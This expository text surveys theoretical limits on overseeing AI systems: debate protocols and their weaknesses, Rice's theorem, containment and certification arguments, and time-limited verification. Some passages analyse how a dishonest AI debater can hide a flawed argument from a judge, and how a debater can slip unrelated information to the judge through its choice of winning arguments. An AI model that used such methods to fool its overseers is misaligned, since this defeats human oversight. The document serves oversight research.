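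Winning the game is also weaker evidence than a proof. If Bob cannot name a step at which p halts, there may be no such step, but he may also have run out of time or secretly be helping Alice. The judge sees only one series of moves and cannot check whether the loser had better moves available.

### Debate between AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this game as a way to train AI systems that are too capable for people to supervise directly. Two systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. The paper's theorem replaces the human with a polynomial-time algorithm and limits each move to polynomial length. With a fixed number of moves, the judge can settle problems at a fixed level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, a time-limited version of the arithmetical hierarchy. If the number of moves can grow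 polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE.

One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

1. Alice has to divide her total between the numbers 0 to 7 and the numbers 8 to 15. She claims 4 and 3. Bob disputes the 3, because only 11 and 13 are prime.
2. Alice claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the two.
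3. She claims one prime in the pair 12 and 13, and one in the pair 14 and 15. Bob disputes the claim about 14 and 15.
4. She claims that 15 is prime. The judge tests this one number, finds that it is 3 × 5, and declares Bob the winner.

For the primes below 2^100, the debate takes about 100 rounds, and the judge still tests only one number. But Bob has to know which half of each range contains the lie, so he needs to count enormous numbers of primes correctly. The theorem allows for this by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy. They say debate will be useful in practice only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they regard as an empirical question.

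A single prover can already convince a fast verifier of anything in PSPACE, but the sum-check protocol needs an exact mathematical description of the computation. Debate adds a second prover because we have no such description of human judgement. We can ask people questions but don't have a program that produces their answers, so the theory of debate treats human judgement as an oracle. In the last step of the sum-check example, the verifier evaluated the expression at 3, 7 and 4. Questions for a human can be written only as strings of 0s and 1s, so we can't ask a person for the value at those points.

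Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that can consult an arbitrary oracle. The theorem about debate still holds for these computations, because the judge can ask the oracle the last question directly.

### Debates in which the honest side has limited time

The 2023 paper also removes the need for the honest debater to have unlimited computing power. In its main protocol, Alice carries out the whole computation and writes down every step. If she has made a mistake, Bob names one wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of T steps, an honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited time. The judge's time grows only with log T, and the number of questions to human raters stays constant. The protocol permits *cross-examination*,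 in which the participants can question separate copies of a debater that have no access to one another's answers.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of such a debate the judge has to read. Suppose the computation is a circuit of 2^20 logic gates, about a million. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's 20-bit message, then three bits of Alice's record, which are the gate's output and its two inputs. More generally, for any problem that a debate of polynomial length can settle, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question. This result again assumes all-powerful debaters.

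Human raters do not always agree, so the 2023 paper also has a version in which Alice predicts how they will split. In its example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaves out one study, and predicts that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to her prediction. The number of raters needed grows with the square of K, a constant that measures how strongly small changes in the raters' opinions can affect the final result. If K is around the square root of T or larger, the guaranteed saving disappears.

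These protocols work only if a person with enough time could have checked the entire argument. The honest debater has to write it out in full and correctly predict human judgement at every step. If the task is to find a solution rather than just carry out instructions, the theorem also assumes that Alice already has a correct one. The protocols don't cover conclusions that an AI system can reach but cannot lay out in steps people could check.

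### Arguments with hidden flaws

Debates like the one about primes are much shorter because Alice never writes out the whole argument. She divides each claim into smaller ones, and Bob chooses which to pursue. But if the debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest Alice can divide a false claim so that nobody can find the false part. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it appeared in experiments.

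Suppose N is the product of two secret primes of 1,000 bits each, and Alice claims that N is prime. She argues that no number in the lower half of the range of possible factors divides N, and that no number in the upper half does either. She can make this argument without knowing the factors. Bob can quickly establish that N is not prime, using a test that does not involve finding a factor. So he knows that one of the two claims is false, but he cannot tell which without factorising N. If he guesses which claim is false at every stage, his chance of reaching a factor is about one in 2^1000.

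The judge in this example could run the fast test, but harder questions may not have one. Bob's failure to find a flaw does not prove that Alice is right. The judge cannot just rule against her either, because a debate about a real prime would look exactly the same.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw, and wins if neither debater can locate it. Alice divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives each one a probability. Alice must then choose a subclaim and state whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If she has divided the possible factors of N into 1,000 ranges, Bob can say that each range has a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. Alice knows no more than he does about where the factors are, so she cannot show that any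 of these probabilities is wrong.

An honest Alice therefore has to find a *stable* argument, meaning one where small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. If she finds one and can answer every subclaim correctly, she wins against any opponent. If she is dishonest, Bob can win on average with not much more computing power than she has, whether or not her argument is stable. But the protocol also rejects true claims that have only unstable arguments, because it cannot distinguish them from false claims with a hidden flaw.

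The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over many questions, so she may get away with some lies. It also requires her strategy to be fixed already, because the proof constructs Bob's strategy by repeatedly playing Alice against herself. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability using the conditional probabilities of subclaims instead of their individual probabilities.

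### Arguments that tolerate a few errors

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both weaknesses with a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim is true if most of the 99 papers on a subject are sound and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't have to know which ones, because a paper picked at random from the 66 has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26%, of being an error. If Alice says that only 50 do and the claim is false, she may be wrong about just one, and Bob's chance of finding it may be as low as 2%.

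To measure this in general, give each subclaim a weight, so that every set of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total over all subclaims is the argument's *fractional block sensitivity*. In the example with 66 papers, each of them gets a weight of 1/17, and the total is about 3.9. Bob can calculate these weights without knowing which subclaims are true. The protocol then works as follows:

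1. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity. If it is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and the debate continues on that subclaim.
4. After d rounds, a human judges the last subclaim.

If Alice's claim is false, her errors in each round form a set whose reversal would change the conclusion. Bob therefore picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ in each round, and catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d over d rounds. With a limit of ρ = 4 and d = 5 rounds, this is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 runs are enough to catch her with probability 99%. If each claim has 99 subclaims, checking every subclaim at every level would take over nine billion judgements. Honesty is now the best strategy for each side whatever the other does,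 and the guarantee holds for each question separately.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only question the human judge. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is right 99% of the time needs at least 0.98 × ρ^d judgements. Arguments in which every subclaim must be true need many judgements, because their sensitivity equals the number of subclaims. Examples include the argument about the factors of N and a long mathematical proof in which every step matters.

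A tolerance for errors can make the second debater unnecessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate requires two AI systems of equal ability, one of which has to be truthful. They construct proofs with a single prover for computations whose result stays the same if a small share of the human answers changes. If the result survives changes to 1% of the answers, the verifier needs on the order of a hundred spot checks, however many answers the computation uses. Their other protocol needs only one question to the oracle, but it requires the oracle's answers to follow a polynomial of low degree. Such an oracle can be evaluated at points like 3, 7 and 4, which is not possible with human judgement.

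Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no protocol with a single prover works efficiently for all computations that use an oracle. If the result depends on each of a million unpredictable oracle answers, the verifier has to check them all. Adding a second debater can help, because the 2023 protocol lets the second debater point to the one wrong answer, but only if that debater can find it.

### Learning to debate in front of a fallible judge

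All these theorems describe what happens when debaters play well, and training may not produce such debaters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn the judge's standards from successive verdicts. It identifies problems that two opposed debaters can never learn to answer correctly, although two cooperating ones would learn after a fixed number of mistakes. An honest winning strategy exists for these problems too, but opposed debaters have no reason to make the moves that would reveal it.

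Wrong verdicts can also do more damage in debate than false corrections do in ordinary online learning, where a learner sees the right answer after each guess. In that setting, k false corrections add only a little more than k mistakes in the long run. Lechner and colleagues show that for any fixed d above 1, there are debate problems that a learner can master with d mistakes if the judge is always right, but on which k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. A judge who is wrong in 1% of debates could therefore produce debaters who are wrong far more often than that.

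*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can often choose among several winning arguments and use this choice to give the judge information unrelated to the question. In the paper's model of the 2023 protocol, a debater can slightly change its probability estimates without losing, and the amount of information it passes on this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

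## Certifying a machine before it runs

Someone who checks a machine's answers one at a time can judge each one as it arrives. Before switching on a powerful machine, people may want stronger assurance, based on its program alone, about everything it will ever do. No general method can provide this for every program, but this result rules out less than some applications of it to AI suggest.

### Rice's theorem

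Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that the halting problem is one case of a general rule. If a property depends only on the function a program computes, and some but not all programs have it, then no Turing machine can decide, for every program, whether the program has that property. Examples are "outputs 0 on every input" and "halts on exactly one input".

The proof turns any method for deciding such a property into a method for deciding the halting problem. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the following version. Suppose that programs that never halt lack the property, and that some program q has it. To find out whether a program p halts, write a new program that first runs p and then, if p halts, runs q on the input. If p halts, the new program computes the same function as q and so has the property.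 If p runs forever, so does the new program, and it lacks the property. If programs that never halt have the property, the same construction works with a q that lacks it.

The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text. A machine can easily check whether a program has at most 100 instructions, or whether it contains an instruction that opens a certain valve.

### The containment argument

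Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, a paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, applied this kind of argument to AI. They imagine a checker called Harm, which takes a program and a description of the state of the world, always stops, and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people. They prove that it cannot exist:

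1. Suppose that Harm exists.
2. For any Turing machine T and input I, write a program that runs T on I, isolated from the outside world, and then carries out a fixed harmful action if T halts.
3. This program harms people exactly when T halts on I.
4. Harm's verdict on the program would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The proof is correct, but it doesn't depend on intelligence, since the program in step 2 can be a few lines long. To extend the result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the system can simulate every Turing machine and that its programming language includes a harmful action. They conclude that no algorithm can decide when to stop the system from acting.

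This argument works only for a system that, on some inputs, makes a harmful action depend on whether an arbitrary computation halts. It is not enough that the system can simulate every Turing machine and that its language includes the harmful action. A program that runs any code its user types in but skips every harmful instruction meets both conditions, yet a checker could easily certify it.

### Replies to the argument

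The theorem concerns all programs, but engineers can write a particular program to be easy to check. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They reply that a superintelligence would need a general-purpose language and would take the state of the world as its input. But a general-purpose language can also be used to write programs that are easy to check. And one proof can cover every input, since a program with no instruction for opening a valve will never open it, whatever input it receives. The theorem does not show whether anyone could build a highly capable system that is easy to check.

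Harm must be right about harmless programs as well as harmful ones. A checker that refuses every program is useless, but it lets no harmful program run. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that, at best, we would have to accept a small but positive error rate. That is true, but all the errors could be refusals of harmless programs.

In the preprint *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) objects to the use of Rice's theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues cite it for the claim that every non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable, and conclude that we might be unable to tell whether a machine is superintelligent. That claim is too broad, as the example of counting instructions shows. Fox develops a separate formalism for traits of machines, such as being contained or moral, and finds that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether a trait is decidable,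 so it may be possible to decide whether an arbitrary machine has such a trait. The argument about Harm survives this objection because it reduces the halting problem to harm without using Rice's theorem.

### Three rules and the oracles they require

Some rules are harder to check than others. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, a preprint, studies a gatekeeper that reads each program an AI assistant submits and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper needs finite evidence that a machine can check. The paper compares three rules:

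- *Safety:* the program never performs a certain forbidden action.
- *Confidentiality:* the program publishes the same outputs whichever of two values a secret has, ignoring differences in timing.
- *Response:* the program eventually answers every request.

| Rule | Level of the set of compliant programs | Can finite evidence expose every violation? | Can it confirm every compliant program? | Does a halting oracle decide it? |
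|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Π1 | yes | no | yes |
| Confidentiality | Π2 | no | no | no |
| Response | Π2 | no | no | no |

The evidence for a safety violation is the number of steps after which the program performs the forbidden action. Confidentiality violations are harder to establish. If a program has published a 0 for one value of the secret and nothing yet for the other, it may have leaked the secret, or the second run may be slower.

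A gatekeeper with a halting oracle can decide safety by asking whether a search for the forbidden action in the program's run would ever succeed. For the other two rules, which are Π2, it can detect every violation but cannot always confirm compliance. An oracle one level higher decides all three rules. Tossing coins does not help. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper without randomness can replace any gatekeeper that is right about every program with probability at least 2/3.

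In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) designs an agent with five separate goals, ranked so that accepting human control comes before being useful. Nayebi proves bounds on how often this agent breaks its safety rules, if its learned goals and its planning are accurate enough. But an attacker might rewrite the agent, so Nayebi also asks whether an overseer could tell if an arbitrary modified agent will ever misbehave. No Turing machine can decide this for every modified agent, by the same reduction from the halting problem. Nayebi then treats a method of oversight as an oracle from some finite level of the arithmetical hierarchy, and concludes that no such method can certify safety over unlimited time.

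This conclusion depends on giving the agents the same oracle as the overseer, because the usual diagonal argument then applies one level up. An overseer with a halting oracle can decide whether a given ordinary program will ever misbehave, as the safety row of the table shows. So the result rules out an overseer that can check every agent at its own level, but not one that can check every agent at a lower level.

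### Finite memory and time limits

Real computers have finite memory, which makes safety decidable in principle. A program that uses m bits of memory has at most 2^m configurations. If it has not performed the forbidden action after 2^m steps, it has repeated a configuration and will never perform that action. For just 100 bits, this test takes about 10^30 steps, or 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second.

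No checker can be right about every program and always answer much sooner than a full simulation would. To prove this, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that runs the checker on itself to predict whether it will perform the forbidden action within T steps, and then does the opposite. If the checker answers well before T steps have passed, the program has time to make that answer wrong. In a test of eight checkers with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, the checker that simulated the program for the full time was right about the program written to defeat it, and the other seven were wrong every time. A check that is always correct therefore cannot always be much faster than running the program in a sandbox, where a monitor blocks the forbidden action. Unlike Rice's theorem, this limit also matters for machines that differ only in speed.

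Unsafe programs that pass a short test are rare among random programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, but a 128-step test detected all the unsafe programs. These results are weak evidence of how well a test would detect an unsafe program that someone designed to pass it.

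According to Gumbau Mezquita, Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that the problem disappears if we build AI systems only from machines that always halt and have finite domains. The finite domain is essential, as a program described by Pérez-Acle shows. On input n, it runs another program p for n steps and outputs 1 if p has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program always halts, but it outputs 0 on every input exactly when p never halts. Gumbau Mezquita objects that, by a theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot, no algorithm can decide which properties hold in all finite systems. But an engineer only needs a certificate for the system about to run, and can ask for a new one whenever that system changes.

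Nayebi proposes a time limit instead. The overseer, given a description of the agent and its environment, picks a horizon of H steps, where H grows at most polynomially with the length of the description. Nayebi states that a fast randomised test can then decide whether the probability of misbehaviour within H steps is zero, and that the test can keep the agent's details private.

Taken literally, this claim is doubtful. Suppose an agent tosses 100 coins and misbehaves exactly when the results solve a given logical formula. The probability of misbehaviour is zero only if the formula has no solution, so the test would quickly determine whether a solution exists, and most computer scientists believe no fast method can do that for every formula. Random testing can detect misbehaviour that is not too rare. If at least one run in 1,000 goes wrong, about 4,600 independent runs will reveal a failure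 with probability at least 99%. Even a perfect test would cover only the first H steps, so it would miss an agent that first misbehaves at step H + 1.

### Accurate systems that people trust

Any certifier that never approves an unsafe program must fail to approve some safe ones, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct such a safe program. The program searches for evidence that would lead the certifier to approve it, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. The search never succeeds, because the certifier would then approve an unsafe program. The program is therefore safe, but the certifier cannot approve it. It consists of the certifier plus a nearly fixed amount of extra code, which was 938 to 949 characters for four certifiers of 64 to 409 characters.

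Anyone who knows the certifier makes no mistakes can work out that this program is safe. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) use this gap to prove a theorem about AI systems in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, a paper for the FORC 2026 conference. They call a system *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know". It is *trusted* if people assume it is accurate. It has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. No system can have all three properties, according to the theorem.

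In the simplest case, the system A always stops. We can then write a program G that runs A on the question of whether G halts. If A outputs "halts", G loops forever, and otherwise it stops. An accurate A cannot output "halts", because that would be false, so G stops. Anyone who trusts A can therefore prove that G halts, but A can never output that answer. To cover systems that toss coins or may run forever, Panigrahy and Sharan use a program that checks a finished record of A's computation, given as input, instead of running A.

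The human's advantage here comes entirely from assuming that A is accurate. A could prove that if it is accurate, then G halts, but it cannot declare that G halts. Another machine that trusted A could solve the problem as easily as a person. Unlike J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose, Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human minds can do something no machine can. They note a central objection to that view, which is that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound either. They also define human-level reasoning so strictly that a system fails by missing a single problem. The theorem therefore allows for an accurate and trusted system that is far better than people at almost everything else. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar limit for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities.

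### What a weaker proof system can establish

Certifiers that rely on formal proofs face a related limit. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system of axioms cannot prove its own consistency if a machine can list the axioms and they include enough arithmetic. Such a system cannot prove the consistency of a stronger system either, because it could then prove its own. It would only need to add that each of its own proofs is also a proof in the stronger system.

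Suppose a program searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic and opens a valve if it finds one that 0 = 1. The program is safe if Peano arithmetic is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe. A certifier that accepts only proofs in Peano arithmetic cannot certify this program, but one that also accepts proofs in set theory can. The second certifier has the same problem with a program that searches for a contradiction in set theory.

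A weaker system can prove useful facts about a stronger one. Gödel showed that if standard set theory without the axiom of choice is consistent, then adding the axiom cannot introduce a contradiction. Peano arithmetic, a weaker system, is enough to prove this. Many safety claims don't depend on the stronger system's consistency. If a program can only search for proofs in set theory and print them, a very weak system can prove that the program never opens a valve, even if set theory is inconsistent.

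### Alexander's ordinal measure

Samuel Alexander, who also worked on the revision of Hibbard's measure, compares machines by their mathematical knowledge in *Measuring the Intelligence of an Idealized Mechanical Knowing Agent* (2019). The machines list mathematical statements and draw conclusions from them. Each machine's score depends on which ordinal numbers it can recognise from programs that name them.

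In one simple naming system, a program prints names of ordinals and itself names the smallest ordinal greater than all of them. A program that prints nothing names 0. A program that prints only that program names 1, and one that prints names for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever names ω, the first infinite ordinal. Some programs, such as one that prints itself, name no ordinal. To recognise a name, a machine has to establish that everything the program prints is also a name, that everything those programs print is too, and so on. A machine's score is the smallest ordinal that is at least as large as every ordinal whose name it recognises.

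Suppose that A and B are truthful, and that A knows B's program and knows that B is truthful. Then A has a higher score than B:

1. A writes a program Q that runs B and prints every program that B declares to be the name of an ordinal.
2. A knows that these declarations are true, so it knows that Q prints only names of ordinals. Q is therefore also a name, and A recognises it.
3. Q's ordinal is larger than every ordinal B recognises. A also recognises the program that prints only Q, which names the next ordinal up, so A's score is above B's.

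It follows that no truthful machine can know both its own program and its own truthfulness, because it would have to outscore itself. Two truthful machines cannot know these things about each other either. There also cannot be an endless series of truthful machines in which each knows the program and truthfulness of the next, because their scores would keep falling, and ordinals cannot decrease forever. Alexander presents this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which machines keep designing more intelligent machines. But the theorem does not apply when a designer builds a machine without knowing that it is truthful.

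The measure leaves out speed, learning, planning, skill at prediction and a great deal of mathematical knowledge. Georg Kreisel proved that adding true statements of arithmetic to a standard theory does not raise the ordinal that the measure assigns to it. One machine could therefore correctly answer many more questions about whether programs halt than another and have the same score.

### Whether a supervisor must be as general as the system it checks

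Alexander's theorem may seem to imply that a supervisor has to outrank the machine it supervises. In a June 2026 preprint, Gumbau Mezquita argues similarly that any adequate supervisor of a general AI system must itself be a general AI system. If so, adding supervisors would always leave an unchecked system at the top.

The preprint makes this claim about supervisors in a remark, not a theorem. The claim is based on a verifier that observes a system's behaviour only on a set of inputs fixed in advance. Such a verifier is easy to fool because it cannot detect a change that affects only one input outside the set. But verifiers need not rely on a fixed set. In the sum-check protocol, the verifier picks its questions at random as it goes, and can check a calculation that it could never carry out itself.

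A verifier can also check a proof about the system, which only requires confirming that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines. A program that does this always halts and is far less general than a universal Turing machine, yet it can check a proof that took a much more capable system years to find. Alexander's theorem doesn't rule this out, because checking a proof doesn't require knowing that all of the other system's statements are true.

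Even if a supervisor did have to be able to simulate every Turing machine, a small interpreter could do it, and nobody would call the interpreter as intelligent as the programs it runs. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about towers of supervisors also assumes that every supervisor keeps modifying itself in ways that may break it. A fixed proof checker doesn't, so people can examine it once and need no further supervisor above it.

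Self-modification by the supervised system makes certification difficult. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain kinds of modification, no algorithm can decide for every system whether the modification changes it from safe to unsafe or from unsafe to safe. This is Rice's theorem applied to a new property. The proof assumes that the modification's effect depends only on the function the system computes, that it makes at least one safe system unsafe, and that a system with no output counts as unsafe both before and after the modification. A designer can avoid the problem by allowing only modifications that come with a proof of safety, or by stopping the system after each change and checking it again.

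### Choices for a checker

Pérez-Acle points out that a checker only needs a set of programs whose membership it can decide, which includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, so it does not have to classify every program. There are several ways to get such a set, and each involves a tradeoff.

The simplest approach is to refuse some safe programs. Linux does this with small extension programs, which it admits only if its verifier can prove them safe. How many safe programs a test refuses depends on how crude it is. Pérez-Acle examined every machine with three to five states in a simple model. A test that admits only machines that contain no forbidden action accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. For confidentiality, a test that admits only machines that publish nothing accepted 35.3% of the safe machines with three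 states and 10.9% of those with five.

Restricting the design can make certification easier. If builders leave out the instruction that opens the valve, or route it through a monitor that can block it, the rest of the program can be as complicated as they like without threatening that rule. However, the system can then no longer use the valve freely, even when opening it would be useful. The wording of a rule also matters, because a short record of a program's behaviour can confirm that it "publishes a signed statement before acting", but no finite record can confirm that it never does something.

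A checker can also require a proof with each program, an approach called *proof-carrying code*. The builder does the hard work of finding the proof, so the checker can be simpler and weaker. It will still reject safe programs that have no proof in the system it accepts. Stronger axioms would let it accept more programs, but those axioms might be wrong. A proof also covers only the event it mentions. For example, a proof that a program never sends a certain command does not show that its other commands are harmless.

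If none of this is practical, the checker can limit how long the program runs. Ethereum, a network that runs programs for its users, charges for each step and stops a program when its budget runs out. Any question about what a program does within such a budget is decidable, though getting the right answer every time may take about as long as running the program. When the budget runs out, the user has to stop the program or run another check.

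## Overseeing AI systems that differ in speed and skill

Most of the results so far compare machines at different levels of the arithmetical hierarchy. They apply directly to AI only if one mind or machine can be at a higher level than another. The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann argued in 2012 that minds could in theory exist at infinitely many levels of computational power, and that human intelligence is no higher than Σ2.

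### Wiedermann's hierarchy of minds

Wiedermann starts with a finite machine that turns an endless stream of inputs into an endless stream of outputs. Because such a machine has only finitely many configurations, he models growth and evolution as an infinite sequence of these machines. Each machine takes over from the previous one and keeps some of its states. The sequence may be one that no program can generate.

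These sequences are exactly as powerful as interactive Turing machines with *advice*, which is outside information that depends only on how many symbols the machine has read. With the right advice, a machine can solve the halting problem. For questions of n bits, the advice is the n-bit program that runs longest before halting. The machine runs it and counts the steps until it halts. Any n-bit program still running after that many steps will never halt. Longer advice makes more problems solvable, so there is an endless hierarchy.

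Wiedermann's case for the Σ2 limit is looser. He cites Penrose's suggestion that human minds might be able to decide Σ2 statements, and a model in which every state of a machine is either red or green. The machine accepts an input by staying green from some point on. It can solve the halting problem by staying red while it runs a program and turning green if the program halts, which is the trial-and-error method. These machines decide exactly the Δ2 sets if they must settle on a colour for every input, and recognise exactly the Σ2 sets if they may keep switching forever when the answer is no.

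Wiedermann concludes that artificial minds will solve the same kinds of problems as people, only faster and more reliably. He adds that no computable growth in computing power could keep up with the busy beaver numbers.

The main objection is that every system anyone has built computes only computable functions. Over any finite period, a mind uses finitely many of Wiedermann's machines, and one program can contain them all, along with the times at which they take over. The whole sequence is uncomputable only if its endless future upgrades follow no computable rule. Upgrades chosen by coin tosses would meet this condition but would not reveal whether a given program halts. Wiedermann accepts that nobody knows how to get useful advice for a chosen problem.

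Quantum computers don't help either, because a Turing machine can simulate them, though perhaps very slowly. Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, call it a misconception that quantum computers make hypercomputation possible. The Σ2 limit is only an upper bound, which even a pocket calculator satisfies. So an overseer and the AI system it oversees are at the same level, and any useful comparison between them must account for time.

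### The time hierarchy theorem

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that more time lets a machine solve more problems. A later, sharper version of their *time hierarchy theorem* compares two time limits, f(n) and g(n), for inputs of length n. If g(n) grows faster than f(n) × log f(n), and a machine can count out g(n) steps within that limit, then some yes-or-no problem can be solved in about g(n) steps but not in about f(n) steps. For example, some problem can be solved in about n³ steps but not in about n² steps.

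The proof is a diagonal argument with a time limit. A machine D takes as input a program p followed by some padding. It runs p on this same input, stops after g(n) steps, and gives the opposite answer if p has finished. The logarithm allows for the extra time it takes to simulate p. If p needed only f(n) steps, D would have time to finish the simulation on a long enough input and would give the opposite answer. So no program that runs in f(n) steps can solve the same problem as D.

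In the results about oracles, we can therefore replace "uncomputable" with "not computable within the time limit". But this is a much weaker obstacle, because a slow machine can find any of the answers by running for longer. When a question has a known time limit, we also know when the machine's answer is final. The theorem also ignores constant factors in running time, so it doesn't separate a laptop from a data centre that is a million times faster.

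The theorem covers a time-limited version of the halting problem, which asks whether a program halts within T steps. A 100-bit T can be almost 2^100, so simulating the program can take far longer than reading the question. No polynomial-time program answers all such questions correctly. Nobody has proved anything similar for most practical problems, such as factorising large numbers. Several of the earlier results therefore need an unproved assumption once we add time limits.

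| Task | Without time limits | With time limits |
|---|---|---|
| Predict every output | as hard as emulation | still implies emulation, but the record can save work |
| Use stored answers | a short record settles many halting questions | a short record probably fails on hard problems, but this is unproved |
| Give probabilities | the mixture of all computable predictors is uncomputable | a finite mixture is computable, but may be too slow |
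| Check one prover's claims | Σ1 claims only | all of PSPACE |
| Predict a weaker machine | possible with a halting oracle | impossible in some cases, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold |

### Prediction, stored answers and checking under time limits

The proof that exact prediction amounts to emulation still works. It turns a predictor that takes at most t steps per output into a program that prints the first n outputs in about n × t steps. If a stream takes longer than this to produce, the predictor must keep making errors on it.

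A single output, however, may be much easier to compute with a record of the earlier outputs than without one. Suppose a machine produces a stream of numbers, each of which is the remainder when the square of the previous number is divided by N, the product of two large secret primes. An observer who knows N can predict each number from the previous one with one multiplication and one division. Someone who has only the first number and wants the trillionth has to repeat this about a trillion times, as far as anyone knows, unless they also know the primes. An observer watching a faster machine can therefore predict outputs that they would not have had time to compute from the first number.

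Stored answers lose much of their value when time is limited. With unlimited time, a machine that knows how many programs on a list halt can find out which ones do by running them all until that many have stopped. If the question is which programs halt within T steps, this method may take T steps, and a machine with that much time can answer without knowing the count.

Some other short record might still help. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton studied this possibility in 1980 for the problem of deciding whether a logical formula has a solution. They showed that if, for each length n, some record of polynomial length let a fast machine decide this for every formula of length n, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Most computer scientists believe that it doesn't collapse, but nobody has proved this.

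Solomonoff's mixture becomes computable if it includes only finitely many predictors, each with a time limit. A mixture of 1,024 predictors with equal weights loses at most ten bits more than the best of them on any sequence, and takes roughly 1,024 times as long to run as one predictor. A mixture of all 100-bit programs would lose at most 100 bits more than the best of them, but it would have to run 2^100 programs at each step. Putnam's construction still applies, so a somewhat faster machine can print a sequence on which the mixture loses at least one bit at every step.

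The full mixture predicted halting answers well because long lists of them have short descriptions. Time limits remove this advantage. The answers to a million questions about which programs halt within T steps can be described by little more than the number T, but turning this description into answers may take T steps, so a predictor with much less time can't use it.

Checking works better. A verifier with unlimited time gains nothing from a single prover, but a fast verifier can use one to check answers to every problem in PSPACE. However, nobody has proved that PSPACE contains a problem the fast verifier could not solve quickly by itself. With two separate provers, it can check answers to every problem in NEXP, and the time hierarchy theorem implies that no polynomial-time program can solve all of these problems without random numbers. The verifier does use random numbers, though, and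 nobody has ruled out a fast program that uses them to solve every NEXP problem.

### Bits that a machine with more time cannot predict

Without time limits, a machine with a halting oracle can learn to predict any sequence that a Turing machine prints. But under time limits, a machine with little time can produce bits that a machine with far more time cannot predict.

A weaker machine can make its output hard for a stronger one to predict by using a *pseudorandom generator*, a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string. The generator is secure if no polynomial-time test can distinguish its output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that this is equivalent to requiring that no polynomial-time predictor, given the earlier bits, can guess the next one correctly noticeably more than half the time. A secure generator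 might take n² steps on a seed of n bits, while a predictor that takes n^10 steps still does hardly better than chance once n is large enough.

A laptop, for example, can turn a secret 256-bit seed into a stream of billions of bits per second. There are only 2^256 possible seeds, so a predictor that uses the majority vote described earlier makes at most 256 errors on this stream. The record therefore soon contains enough information to identify the seed. But each vote requires running the generator on about 10^77 seeds. A computer that could test 10^30 seeds per second would need more than 10^39 years to try them all once.

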